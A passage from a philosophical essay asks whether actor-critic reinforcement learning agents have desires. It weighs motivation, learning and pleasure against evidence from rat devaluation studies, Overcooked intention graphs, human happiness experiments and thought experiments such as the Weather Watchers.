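The experimenters then let rats eat some of the pellets before the test, without being able to perform either action. Rats that ate them while hungry behaved as before when tested full. Rats that ate them while full now also performed the first action less. Like the actor-critic agent, the rats needed new experience before the first action changed, but for them experience of the pellets was enough. The agent in the worked example kept pressing even after it had experienced bad pellets. Dayan concludes that an evaluation of the final outcome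 partly determines the first action.

Following Dickinson and Balleine, Dayan attributes these results to two motivational systems. One responds to hunger at once and controls reactions to food and to cues for it. The other controls actions the animal has learned in order to get something. It can use expectations about what an action will produce, but a rat that hasn't yet tried the food while full will keep working for it when full, even though it wouldn't eat it.

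Dayan's own model adds an innate evaluator whose rating of food falls as soon as the animal is full. It also adds a habit system, in which the current state determines the response and the prediction error determines how vigorously the animal makes it. Choices between actions depend on advantages. The advantage of an action is its value minus the value of the state:

A(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x)

Suppose one action in a state is worth 1 and the other 0. If the animal chooses each half the time, the state is worth 0.5 and the better action has an advantage of 0.5. Once the animal always chooses the better action, the state is worth 1 and the advantage is 0. Dayan proposes that chosen actions become habits in this way. In the simulations, advantages depended partly on learned predictions of which states would follow an action, so eating the pellets while full could change the choice of an earlier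 action. It had this effect only between about the 25th and the 75th iteration of learning, before the advantage shrank away.

The model doesn't fit the usual picture of habits perfectly. In it, a new habit becomes directly sensitive to devaluation because the animal's general motivation controls how vigorously it responds, whereas Adams's overtrained rats kept pressing. Dayan notes that experiments haven't settled whether habits are completely automatic and don't fully determine the model's details. If the model is roughly right, a rat's habits differ from a policy, which acts without the critic, because a signal based on value also affects whether the habit is worth carrying out.

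### Agency without a model of outcomes

A policy that fails the devaluation test can still meet some criteria for agency. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, defends the practice of calling reinforcement learning systems "agents" and withholding the word from systems trained by supervised learning, where training compares each output with a known correct answer. Both kinds of system satisfy Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. An image classifier, for example, learns to output "cat" for pictures of cats.

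Butlin argues that reinforcement learning differs from training a classifier because it is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning what they lead to. A pole balancer's push affects the next state it receives, and training favours pushes that make later states easier to handle. A classifier's answer normally has no effect on the next picture it receives. By this reasoning, the two-lever agent is a marginal case, because every pull ends the episode and there are no later inputs to exploit. Butlin's argument also resembles the function version of the action-based theory, because it refers to how training shaped the system as well as to what the system now does.

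In a later article, Butlin (2023) argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The agent with a model that stopped pressing on the first trial would be in the second group, but a policy alone would not. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a stricter standard, defining an agent by its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. On that definition, the standard actor-critic agent isn't an agent, because it never represents what would happen if it acted differently.

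These claims are about agency, and conclusions about desire don't follow directly from them. Something could be a minimal agent in Butlin's sense even if all its actions were habits.

### Ascribing desires from behaviour

In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) built a method for observers who can study an agent's behaviour but not its internals. They tested it on agents that play Overcooked-AI, a simplified cooking game for two players. The agents score points only when they deliver soup, which they make by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup to cook and scooping it into a dish.

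The method starts with a record of 1,500 episodes. A human observer chooses a short description of each state, such as what the agent is holding and whether the soup is ready. The program then counts how often the agent takes each action in each state, and how often each new state follows. These counts form a policy graph, which shows the agent's likely moves.

Next, the observer proposes desires. A desire consists of a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire in those states. For delivering soup, the states are those where the agent holds soup and faces the service area, and the action is to interact with the service area. The agent's "intention" to fulfil a desire from its present state is the total probability, over all possible routes, that it will do so. If an agent holding soup walks to the service area with probability 0.8 and then delivers with probability 0.9, and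 otherwise abandons the soup for good, its intention to deliver is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

The observer attributes an intention only when this number reaches a chosen threshold, which was 0.5 in the main comparisons. The two summary measures are the share of time in which the agent has an attributed intention and the probability that it fulfils an intention once attributed.

The researchers compared agents trained by reinforcement learning, an agent trained to imitate human players, and an agent that acted at random. The conference paper covers two kitchen layouts, and a longer version, *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), covers five. In one layout, where a counter separates the two players, the researchers attributed an intention to a trained agent 77 percent of the time, and the agent fulfilled it with a probability of 91 percent. In a cramped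 kitchen, the agents divided the work, one mostly cooking and the other mostly delivering. The researchers attributed an intention to the delivering agents only about 15 percent of the time, because these agents appeared idle while waiting for soup.

The measure can also show when an agent is wavering. In the cramped kitchen, one agent holding a dish in front of a finished pot had only a 0.505 probability of delivering the soup. Its partner often picked up a dish too and then stopped cooking, so the agent frequently let the partner deliver the soup instead.

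This is good evidence about what the agents tend to bring about, including things that earned them no direct reward, such as putting onions in pots. But it is weaker evidence of desire. The random agent also scored highly on fulfilling its attributed intentions, because in a few states almost anything it did would soon fulfil one. In the cramped kitchen it spent less than 0.1 percent of its time in those states, and the fulfilment score alone doesn't show how rarely it had an intention. Also, with a threshold of 0.5, an agent that chose between two levers by tossing a fair coin would count as intending to pull both.

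The desires come from the observer. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call them hypotheses about expected behaviour. The agents showed no intentions on the side of the divided kitchen without access to the pots or the service area, so the researchers suggest testing other desires there, such as putting an onion on the counter. They defend attributing intentions to agents as practical and useful, but accept that it may not be strictly correct.

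Montese (2026), who has applied the same method to self-driving cars, points out in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the measure also mixes how strongly an agent pursues an outcome with how easy the outcome is to reach. An intention of 0.6 could belong to an agent that always tries and succeeds 60 percent of the time, or to one that tries 60 percent of the time and always succeeds. Montese proposes comparing the intention with the highest value it could have if the agent chose the best action at every step. This maximum would be 0.6 for the first agent and 1 for the second, so only the second would fall short of it.

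The choice of description matters too. In a toy example from the longer version, an agent at a traffic light always goes up on green and always goes left on yellow. Green appears 5 percent of the time and yellow 50 percent. An observer who doesn't distinguish the two colours will find that the agent goes up only 5 times in 55, or about 9 percent of the time, and will miss that it always goes up on green. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference. If they are right, a better description of the kitchen would improve the observer's predictions but wouldn't reveal the agent's desires independently of any description.

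If an observer proposed that Radioman desires to turn on radios, this measure would give him an intention close to 1 whenever he was near a radio. The measure formalises the simple version of the action-based theory, using a probability instead of a disposition, so it has the same difficulty with tics and habits. It also doesn't settle Butlin's question, because the agent trained to imitate people could show the same pattern of intentions as one that learned from the consequences of its own actions.

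### Many routes to one outcome

Defenders of the policy can reply that these comparisons are unfair. A stutter is a single movement and Radioman's quirk is little more, but a good Overcooked policy gets soup to the service area from many positions, with either pot, and around a partner who keeps getting in the way. This flexibility also means that the policy has fewer desires on the simple version, because the different routes involve different steps and side effects but all tend to get the soup delivered. Similarly, a pole balancer pushes left in some states and right in others, and all of its pushes tend to keep the pole up. On this reply, the policy has much of what the belief version requires, since it is ready to use many means, although it has no beliefs about them.

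The weakness of the reply is that the agent may have a range of routes only in situations that training covered. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an episode in which an agent stood by the service area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. This had never happened in the 1,500 recorded episodes. The agent alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face another direction, and it didn't deliver the soup. The researchers suggest that it had learned to keep the counter clear and had never met an onion there while holding soup. A person who wanted to deliver the soup would ignore the onion. But people also freeze in unfamiliar situations, so one failure doesn't show that the agent had no aim in familiar ones.

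The devaluation test doesn't refute the reply either. It shows that a policy doesn't respond when the reward changes, which counts against a desire for reward. But if the policy desires delivered soup for its own sake, it should go on delivering soup after the reward has gone, just as someone who loves cooking may go on cooking for friends without being paid. We would expect persistence without reward from an intrinsic desire as well as from a habit.

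A better test would keep the outcome the same and change which actions lead to it. Suppose the designer turns learning off and rewires the two-lever agent's levers so that the right one now does everything the left one did. The policy will keep pulling left, so it didn't have even a simple desire for what the left lever used to do. But if the designer moves the service area in Overcooked, a policy whose input includes the direction of the service area could walk to the new place without further training. To do this, it must have learned to use that input in general, and not just to follow a fixed path through one kitchen.

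## Does any component play the role of pleasure?

A policy that can find a relocated service area meets some of the requirements for the motivational role, but nothing in it resembles pleasure when the soup arrives. The actor-critic algorithm has no variable for pleasure, so to find what could play the hedonic role, we have to look for a quantity in the algorithm that changes as pleasure does.

The plausible candidates for the role of pleasure are the reward, the critic's value for the current state, the prediction error, and a running average of recent errors. They differ clearly when the monkey learns that a light predicts juice worth 1. For the running average, the table uses a fading sum that halves the old total at each event and adds the new error.

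| Candidate | Light, first trial | Juice, first trial | Light, after training | Juice, after training | No juice, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Critic's value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction error | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Fading sum of errors | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

If pleasure is the reward, the juice is as pleasant on the thousandth trial as on the first, but nothing corresponds to disappointment when the juice doesn't come. If pleasure is the critic's value, the trained monkey enjoys the light but gets no pleasure from drinking, because no further reward follows the juice. This option seems the least likely, although anticipation can be pleasant. If pleasure is the error, the monkey enjoys the light, dislikes missing the juice and is indifferent to juice it fully expected. If pleasure is the fading sum of recent errors, the pleasure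 of the light continues while the monkey drinks.

### Liking as the reward

*Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (Tomasik, 2014) suggests that incoming rewards may trigger liking when they become conscious. In this account, the prediction error drives learning, and the agent's action inclinations, such as the two-lever agent's preferences, may trigger wanting even when no new reward arrives. This division follows animal studies in which changing dopamine levels alters how strongly animals pursue a reward but often not how much they seem to enjoy it.

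Tomasik separates liking from the error mainly because of timing. After training, the dopamine burst comes at the cue, but we know from our own experience that the main pleasure of a reward comes from consuming it. This is convincing for a cold drink but less so for good news, where there may be nothing to consume later. Khan, for example, feels pleasure when she reads that the abolition bill has passed.

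Some engineers have built agents on a similar assignment. Cos, Cañamero and colleagues (2013), in *Hedonic Value*, gave a simulated agent three internal variables (nutrition, stamina and restlessness), each with a setpoint. The agent could eat, rest in a shelter or interact with an object, and an actor-critic algorithm learned which to do. After each behaviour, the agent computed a "hedonic value" from its own condition and used it as the reward. Leaving out a factor that makes the reward larger where useful objects are rarer, the formula is:

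reward = (how far the agent has moved towards its setpoints) / (how far it still has to go)

The researchers ran the agent twenty times in each of three environments and measured how many behaviours it needed to get from a random condition to a comfortable one. After learning, it needed 11 on average where every object served every need, 18 where objects were useful but more specialised, and 26 where they were scarce. In the richest environment, the agent's choices came to match its most urgent need 72 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. This is close to the best it could do, because it chose at random a fifth of the time to explore.

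If hunger is the only need, the formula gives a larger reward for the same meal when the agent is nearly full than when it is hungry, although Cos and colleagues begin from the observation that food becomes less pleasant as one fills up. A meal that lowers hunger from 0.9 to 0.8 gives a reward of 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, while one that lowers it from 0.2 to 0.1 gives 0.1/0.1 = 1.

*Learning Goal-based Movement via Motivational-based Models in Cognitive Mobile Robots* (Berto, Costa and colleagues, 2023) treated pleasure as a separate quantity. One version of the simulated robot learned only from reductions in its need for energy. Another also received a fixed amount of pleasure from each charging spot. Pleasure changed what the robots learned, mainly in those that used energy slowly, and the robots ignored it when their survival was at risk.

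In both projects, however, the number that the designers call pleasure is a reward or part of one. The agents would have learned and acted the same way if the designers had called it "bonus". The experiments show that an agent can benefit from a reward that depends on its internal state or on fixed preferences, but they don't give a reason to think that this reward is pleasure and not just a learning signal.

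### Adding a constant to every reward

A more basic problem with treating the reward as pleasure is that a designer can change the reward's sign without changing what the agent does, yet we naturally read a positive reward as pleasant and a negative one as unpleasant.

An earlier essay by Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, describes a pole balancer from a software library. Its reward is 0 when the pole is almost upright, −1 when the pole tilts, and −1,000 when the pole falls. Tomasik compares this to a scientist who keeps hurting a small creature in a box, and says that doing this to an animal would be an outrage. If 1,000 is added to every reward, the creature gets 1,000 treats when the pole is almost upright, 999 when it tilts and none when it falls, and the scientist seems generous.

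Suppose the task never ends, because a mechanism sets the pole upright after each fall. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, each state's value gains the discounted sum of all the extra rewards to come:

new value = v(S) + c + γc + γ²c + … = v(S) + c/(1 − γ)

The gain is the same for every state and every policy, so whichever policy was best before is still best. The prediction error doesn't change either:

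new error = (R + c) + γ[v(S′) + c/(1 − γ)] − [v(S) + c/(1 − γ)]

= R + γv(S′) − v(S) + c − (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ)

= δ + c − c = δ

We can check this with the push that moved a leaning pole from a state rated −0.8 to one rated −0.3. With γ at 0.9, the push had an error of 0.53. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the push earns 1 instead of 0, and the two ratings rise by 10, to 9.2 and 9.7. The error is still 1 + 0.9 × 9.7 − 9.2 = 0.53.

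This assumes that the critic's estimates have already adjusted. If both critics start at 0, the agent with the higher rewards will have larger errors at first, and the two agents may learn different things for a while. But if the designer also raises that agent's starting estimates by 10, and both agents get the same random draws, they will behave identically forever.

So in a continuing task, neither the sign of the reward nor the sign of the critic's value by itself distinguishes pleasure from displeasure. Tomasik finds it absurd that a minus sign could make one agent suffer and another enjoy itself when both behave and learn identically, though someone could insist that it can. In a computer, he notes, a minus sign is only a different pattern of 0s and 1s. He also quotes the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert, who points out that a robot with raised rewards would still yell for help when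 injured, so raising them doesn't seem to have removed any pain.

The change does not affect comparisons between numbers. The error stays the same, and so does an action's advantage, because the action's value and the state's value rise by the same amount. Someone who thinks the reward plays the role of pleasure could therefore say that liking depends on how a reward compares with others. In one of Tomasik's examples, a robot senses light, temperature and its own energy level, and broadcasts whichever reward differs most from that reward's past average. Rewards far above the average would represent pleasure, and those far below it pain. But comparing a reward with its past average is already close to computing a prediction error.

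The argument doesn't cover tasks that the agent can end. Suppose the pole balancer's episode ends when the pole falls, the reward is −1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, and the designer subtracts 1 from every reward. Keeping the pole up forever now gives a return of −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, while dropping it at once gives −2, so the agent will learn to drop the pole.

Tomasik considers defining a zero point for pleasure by counting an experience as good if the agent would prefer it to nothing at all. But he objects that pleasure and pain would still feel different to him if he knew exactly when he would die, and that a simple agent has no concept of death. The agent also learns nothing after its life ends, so what it avoids depends on the value estimate its designer gave to being dead.

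Tomasik finds it more plausible that the difference between pleasure and pain is one between seeking and avoiding. An agent has to avoid injury, because if repair were rewarding, it would injure itself in order to be repaired. Yet it is hard to say whether the pole balancer is seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fall. The question may have an answer for humans, since Tomasik cites evidence that our brains have separate systems for approach and avoidance, which use dopamine and serotonin respectively, while the standard agent has only one error signal for both.

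### Better than expected

In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder argues that to be pleased is to represent a net increase in the satisfaction of one's desires relative to what one expected, and to be displeased is to represent a net decrease. The change is net because a person can have several desires at stake at once, as when Nora's tea arrives just as she hears that she has lost her job. Since pleasure is a representation, it can be mistaken. For example, a drug can please someone whose desires are no better satisfied than before.

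On this theory, the prediction error is the candidate for the role of pleasure. According to the original reward theory, an agent's reward measures how well things are going by its desires. The prediction error measures how much better things are going than the agent predicted, as when the news of the abolition bill exceeded Khan's prediction. If Shea is right that the error represents the difference between a reward and its estimate, then it has nearly the same content that Schroeder attributes to pleasure.

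However, Schroeder thinks the learning signal causes pleasure but isn't pleasure itself, which occurs in another part of the brain. The standard agent uses the error only to update the critic and the actor, and no other component represents how things are going. So on Schroeder's theory, the agent has something like the normal cause of pleasure, but may lack pleasure itself.

The error also fits some familiar kinds of displeasure. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* describes a cleaning robot that earns reward from dust and is on its way to a dusty room. When it finds the door locked, its estimate of future reward drops and it gets a negative error, although it wasn't due to receive any reward yet. The chapter compares this with learning that an event one was looking forward to has been cancelled. The reward can't explain this disappointment because it is 0 before and after the news.

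Experiments on people provide more direct evidence. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, scanned the brains of 26 people while each made 150 choices between a guaranteed sum of money and a gamble. When someone chose the gamble, its outcome appeared six seconds later. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider to show how happy they felt at that moment. They started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average, but they didn't become happier. Their average rating, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

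The researchers modeled each rating as a constant plus three weighted sums in which older choices counted less: certain rewards, the expected values of the chosen gambles, and the prediction errors when the gambles paid out. The average forgetting factor was 0.61, so a pound won five choices earlier had about 8 percent of the effect of a pound just won. On average, the model accounted for 47 percent of the variation in a person's ratings. All three weights were positive, and prediction errors had a larger weight than expected values.

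The case for the error depends on that last result. Suppose a gamble pays £2 or nothing with equal probability, for an expected value of £1. Taking it raises happiness by the weight on expected value. Winning then adds the weight on errors times £2 − £1, and losing subtracts the same amount. If the two weights were equal, the expected value would cancel out, and happiness would depend only on recent rewards. With made-up weights of 4 for expected value and 8 for errors, and ignoring fading, happiness rises by 4 + 8 = 12 points after a win and falls by 8 − 4 = 4 after a loss. The loss leaves someone less happy than before the gamble, even though they lose no money.

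Rutledge and colleagues tested the model in three more experiments. In one, 22 people could see their total earnings at all times, to check whether the slider had been measuring beliefs about money. The pattern of weights was the same. In another, with 21 people, half of the gambles ended without showing the outcome. A higher expected value made people happier even when they never saw the result. When they did see it, their happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expected value. The model with prediction errors fitted somewhat better than one that used the gamble's payoff, accounting for a median of 43 percent of the variation in happiness, compared with 39 percent.

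The last experiment used a smartphone game with 18,420 unpaid players, who made over 200,000 ratings. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups of 200. All three weights were positive in every group, and the weight on errors was larger than the weight on expected values in all but one group.

Later work mostly agrees. *Testing a computational model of subjective well-being* (Vanhasbroeck et al., 2021) is a preregistered replication of the study. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, reports that it mostly confirmed the original results. *Dissociable roles of reward prediction error in the contrasting mood dynamics* again found the larger weight on errors in a laboratory sample, two online samples and a clinical sample. But the result may not hold for everyone. In *Mood computational mechanisms underlying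 increased risk behavior in adolescent suicidal patients*, the best model differed between groups, and for patients with suicidal thoughts or behaviour it used the rewards they received but not the error.

In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had 75 participants repeatedly choose between two cars to try to win points. In one task, the better car won 80 percent of the time. In the other, the probabilities changed. The number of points at stake was unrelated to the chance of winning, so it didn't help participants learn which car was better. Their happiness depended on the error in their expectation of winning, not on the error in the points they expected. For example, someone who expects to win with a probability of 0.8 has an error of 0.2 after a win and −0.8 after a loss, whatever the size of the prize. This supports a link between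 happiness and learning, but it doesn't match the standard agent, whose error includes the size of the reward.

### Pleasure and mood

All these experiments measured how happy people were in general, but the hedonic role requires pleasure in a particular outcome, such as Nora's pleasure in her tea. A fading sum of errors isn't about anything in particular, and it can stay positive just after a loss if the person won a lot earlier. So the sum seems a better candidate for mood than for pleasure in an outcome.

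Bennett, Davidson and Niv (2021), in *A model of mood as integrated advantage*, propose that how good or bad a mood is depends on a running average of advantages. As in the model of habits, an advantage compares the chosen action with what the agent usually does in that state. On average, the prediction error after an action equals its advantage, so the earlier models of mood are closely related to this one.

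The advantage and the prediction error can still differ because of luck. Suppose a risky lever pays 2 or nothing with equal probability, a safe lever always pays 0.5, and the agent pulls each half the time. The risky lever is worth 1 and the state 0.75, so pulling the risky lever has an advantage of 0.25. If it pays nothing, the prediction error is −0.75, but it was still the better choice. An agent that knew these values could be in a good mood after a bad result. The model also allows for regret, since learning that another option would have paid more makes the chosen one look worse. The main support for the model is that it explains effects on mood that psychologists had already found.

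The constant in Rutledge and colleagues' model, rather than either version of the average, accounts for how happy a person is to begin with. Errors only move happiness above and below this baseline. The study of suicidal patients found that the baseline was lower in people with more symptoms of depression. So the difference between a depressed person and a cheerful one may be mostly in the constant, which the errors don't explain.

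The brain scans also suggest that the signal and the feeling are different. During the choices and outcomes, activity in the ventral striatum, a target of dopamine neurons, predicted the next happiness rating. But while people considered how happy they were, their ratings correlated with activity in the right anterior insula and not in the ventral striatum. This resembles Schroeder's picture, in which a learning signal causes pleasure elsewhere in the brain. However, the researchers found no significant evidence that the striatal activity connected the events to the ratings.

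### When the errors vanish

The view that pleasure is prediction error has a serious problem. An agent's average error shrinks to 0 as its predictions become correct, so an agent that has learned its environment well would get no pleasure from it on balance, however good the environment is.

In the two-lever agent, the errors from repeatedly pulling left keep halving, so they add up to 2 even if the agent collects a million rewards. If the critic's step size were 0.1 instead of 0.5, they would add up to 10. So if the error were pleasure, the slower learner would get five times as much pleasure from the same rewards. Random payouts wouldn't change these totals on average, because the positive and negative errors they add cancel out.

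Those who identify pleasure with the error can say that people are like this too. People adapt to lasting changes in their circumstances (the "hedonic treadmill"), and Rutledge and colleagues think their model could explain this. That is plausible for salaries and houses, but it is much less plausible that Nora gets no pleasure from her usual cup of tea because she knows exactly how it will taste. A defender could reply that her reward system's prediction fades between cups, so the tea keeps turning out slightly better than predicted. Fading would also explain why a food tastes better after a long time without it, but the standard critic's estimates don't fade.

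Dayan (2022), in *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests another answer. Food matters to an animal because it is nourishing, but digestion takes a long time, and by then it is hard to tell which action deserves the credit. Taste provides an immediate guess. Dayan proposes that liking is this guess, which the body can later cancel. In his model, a quantity φ (phi) stands for the guess and enters the prediction error as a difference between states. With no discounting, the error is:

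δ = R + [φ(S′) − φ(S)] + v(S′) − v(S)

In Dayan's simulations, a morsel of food appeared on 30 percent of trials and provided nourishment worth 1 several steps later. Without the guess, the critic was slow to learn that the starting state was worth 0.3. With φ at 1 from the first taste until digestion, it learned this value much faster. In both cases, once learning was complete, errors remained only at the start of a trial. They were +0.7 when food appeared and −0.3 when it didn't, which average to 0 across trials.

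The guess doesn't affect what the agent finally learns, because whatever it adds when the animal tastes the food is subtracted later. A very sweet food with no nourishment might add 2 in the mouth and lose 2 during digestion. So the animal may like a food it doesn't learn to seek, and seek a nourishing food with little taste.

Dayan locates hedonic value in the change in φ. This avoids both earlier problems. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change φ, and the change in φ doesn't shrink with practice, because the taste system produces it with every mouthful. Nora's hundredth cup could then please her as much as her first. But φ also has to fall from 1 back to 0 during digestion, and Dayan needs a reason to count the rise as pleasure without counting the fall as equally unpleasant.

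The standard actor-critic agent has no φ. A designer could add one, or get the same learning by starting the critic's estimates at the values of φ. Dayan rejects this starting point as a model of animals because taste and learning seem to be separate mechanisms. But two artificial agents could learn in the same way even if only one had a component for liking.

### Pleasure without consciousness

Even if one of these numbers behaved exactly as pleasure does, it might not be pleasure, because we normally think of pleasure as something felt. Tomasik's proposal about liking requires the reward to become conscious, and he thinks that even present-day agents meet this condition to a very small degree. He argues that consciousness has no sharp boundary, because if it had appeared all at once during evolution, an unconscious mother and father would have had a fully conscious child. He also argues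 that several leading theories of consciousness apply, in a minimal way, to simple programs. For example, if consciousness means making information available to many processes, an agent that sends its state and reward to several parts of itself is slightly conscious.

The sceptical answer is that such a program has no subjective experience. *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, which uses simple computational models to study the evolution of happiness, describes such models as "obviously devoid of any phenomenality or subjectivity". On this view, the reward or the error can at most play pleasure's role in learning.

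Tomasik's evolutionary argument doesn't refute the sceptic, because consciousness may increase gradually among animals with brains without extending down to a table of two preferences. He also sets aside the theory that consciousness depends on the electrochemistry of biological brains. He considers it the least plausible theory, but anyone who accepts it will reject his conclusion about programs.

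The happiness experiments give a better reason for doubt than the sceptic's "obviously", which isn't an argument either. When Rutledge and colleagues fitted their model, a computer calculated the fading sums that matched each person's ratings, and few people would think the computer was happy. Tomasik could answer that the computer didn't use the sums to choose or learn, as an agent uses its error. The number's role would then matter as well as its size, but anyone who thinks pleasure has to be felt will want to know why that role should produce a feeling.

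## Which role must a theory of desire treat as essential?

The standard actor-critic agent separates the three roles of desire. Its policy selects its actions, its reward and prediction error drive its learning, and it may have nothing that counts as pleasure. If only one role is essential to desire, whether the agent wants anything depends on which role that is. Philosophers usually test such claims by describing a creature that has some of the roles but not others and asking whether it has desires.

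### Motivation and the Weather Watchers

In everyday thinking, motivation has the strongest claim to being essential to desire. People explain what someone did by what she wanted, and they expect her to go for what she wants most. In *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, Burdman (2025) calls this the "law of desire": someone who wants two incompatible things will, other things being equal, act on the stronger desire if she acts at all.

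The best-known counterexample to the view that desire is a disposition to act comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality* (1994). Strawson imagines the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the surface of their planet. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they take a deep interest in the local weather. But their bodies can't act, and they aren't even disposed to behave in any way. Still, a Weather Watcher that delights in sunshine and dreads hail seems to want sunshine. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, who hold the dispositional view, discuss this case among several others, and according to the blog Atheist Ethicist (2018) they seem to have found it especially troubling.

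Someone who treats motivation as essential to desire can say that a Weather Watcher would bring about sunshine if it could. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, objects that this condition is so broad that it makes the claim trivial, because anyone who wants something would, other things being equal, bring it about if they could. Tan objects that a disposition to act requires an ability to act, since otherwise people would also be disposed to photosynthesise, levitate and walk through walls.

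Tan's principle seems too strong. Burdman borrows a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which lightning leaves a man permanently unable even to try to act. Some of his desires still had more motivational strength than others when the lightning struck. But this case helps with paralysis more than with the Weather Watchers, whose feelings were never connected to a body that could move.

A better reply is that Strawson includes desires in his description of the creatures, so the story can't prove that they have any. It only tests whether we find the description coherent. Someone who thinks that wanting involves motivation to act could say that the Weather Watchers enjoy sunshine and hope for it but don't want it. That seems strained, because hoping for sunshine is very close to wanting it.

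The story doesn't show that pleasure is essential either. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees that it defeats the view of wanting as a disposition to act, but finds that Strawson gives little argument for his alternative. Tan uses the Weather Watchers to defend the view that learning is essential. Strawson doesn't specify whether sunshine teaches them anything, so defenders of either role can cite them.

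More ordinary cases also count against treating motivation as essential to desire. A person can want pi to be a rational number, and some mathematicians want P = NP to be true, which would make many hard computing problems tractable. Nothing they do could make either true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reply, that these are wishes and not desires. David Wall replies instead that such people do have dispositions to act, but reasonable people are unlikely to act on them.

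Tan answers the point about wishes well. Someone who wishes for a thing and then discovers a way to get it may start to pursue it, but their attitude to it is the same and only their belief about what they can do has changed. Milligan adds that a desire for something beyond anyone's power can be serious because it comes from concern for other people. For example, a widow might want her husband's last hours to have been painless, and calling this a wish would not make it less serious.

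A defender can still limit the theory to desires to act, as Mele does. Burdman points out that this makes the theory less general. Motivation would then be essential to one large class of desires, and the widow's desire would need a different account.

### Pleasure and the morphine study

Pleasure accounts for the Weather Watchers' desires, and Smithies gives further reasons to treat it as essential in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*. He thinks pleasure explains how people know what they want, since someone who wonders whether she wants another glass of wine only has to notice how the thought of one feels. He also thinks it explains why desires give people reasons to act, which Radioman's urge doesn't seem to do.

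Smithies also adapts David Lewis's example of a man who feels pain as other people do but whose pain has very different causes and effects. In Smithies's version, the man hates the feeling of a flame under his hand, but the feeling moves him to keep his hand there. It seems right that he wants the pain to stop, though nothing in him works towards stopping it.

In Smithies's theory, to want something is to feel pleasure, or be disposed to feel it, in what one imagines when one imagines having it. He defines desire by this pleasure rather than by the pleasure of getting the thing because some desires disappear once a person knows they will be satisfied. For example, a sports fan might long to see a rare game again but lose all interest once she knew that she would.

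The strongest evidence against treating pleasure as essential comes from *The reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in post-addicts* (Lamb, Preston and colleagues, 1991), which Tan cites. The researchers tested five volunteers with a history of injecting heroin. Once each weekday, a volunteer could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times, and every hundredth press briefly turned on a light. Each dose was available for a week. The researchers also measured how much the volunteers liked the drug and whether they could detect and identify it.

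| Dose of morphine | Volunteers who kept working for it | What they reported feeling |
|---|---|---|
| None (placebo) | None | The baseline for comparison |
| 3.75 mg | Four of five | No different from placebo |
| 7.5 and 15 mg | All five | Inconsistent effects |
| 30 mg | All five | Liked the drug and identified it as "dope" |

Lamb and colleagues collected ratings alongside the lever-pressing, and found only that the volunteers rated the lowest dose no differently from placebo. This is slightly weaker than Tan's report of a "worthless" rating, but it is still puzzling that the volunteers gave the same reports about two injections and pressed a lever 3,000 times for only one of them.

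Someone who thinks pleasure is essential to desire can reply that there were only five volunteers, and that rating scales can miss a faint pleasure. Smithies could add that what matters is how pleasant the volunteers found the thought of the next injection, not how much they liked the last one. On that view, the thought of 3.75 milligrams must have been more pleasant than the thought of placebo, even though the injections felt alike, and it is hard to see where the extra pleasure would come from.

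The defender could also say that the volunteers pressed the lever out of compulsion, not because they wanted the low dose. A later experiment counts somewhat against this. Heishman, Schuh and Schuster, in *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, let subjects work for morphine or for an alternative reward. When the alternative was raised to $2, subjects worked less for the lowest dose that had kept them working, but no less for the highest dose. People usually give up things they want only a little when they are offered something better.

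Tan also describes people taking chlorpromazine, which dulls the feelings that normally accompany eating, walking or talking. They still do these things, and they don't become noticeably better at dieting or giving up smoking. We would expect them to if the drug had removed their appetites.

Smithies has a reply that would cover this case. He imagines a depressed woman who asks a barman to leave a game on the television but feels nothing as she watches. He argues that her depression masks her disposition to feel pleasure without removing it. He concedes that the difference between masking and removing a disposition is hard to explain, but thinks everyone who appeals to dispositions has this problem. The problem is more serious here than he allows, because our best evidence that the woman still has the disposition is that she asked the barman to keep the game on. If we know about her desire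 through what it moves her to do, then his account still relies heavily on motivation.

### A creature that can't learn and a creature that only learns

The morphine study doesn't settle whether motivation or learning is essential, because volunteers who keep pressing a lever all week show both. To test the learning role, we need a creature that pursues its goals while something blocks its learning. Suppose this creature is Nora, and that her learning can be blocked in three ways.

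In the mildest case, a drug stops the connections in Nora's brain from changing. Her reward system still produces a signal in response to tea, but she learns nothing from it. The reward theory implies that she still wants tea, because the theory requires a signal that could cause learning, whether or not it does.

A stronger drug stops the signal itself for an evening. Schroeder's definition covers this case too, because under that definition a desire is a lasting way of being organised, not an episode of learning. Nora's brain stays organised this way under the drug, as a lamp stays wired to its switch during a power cut.

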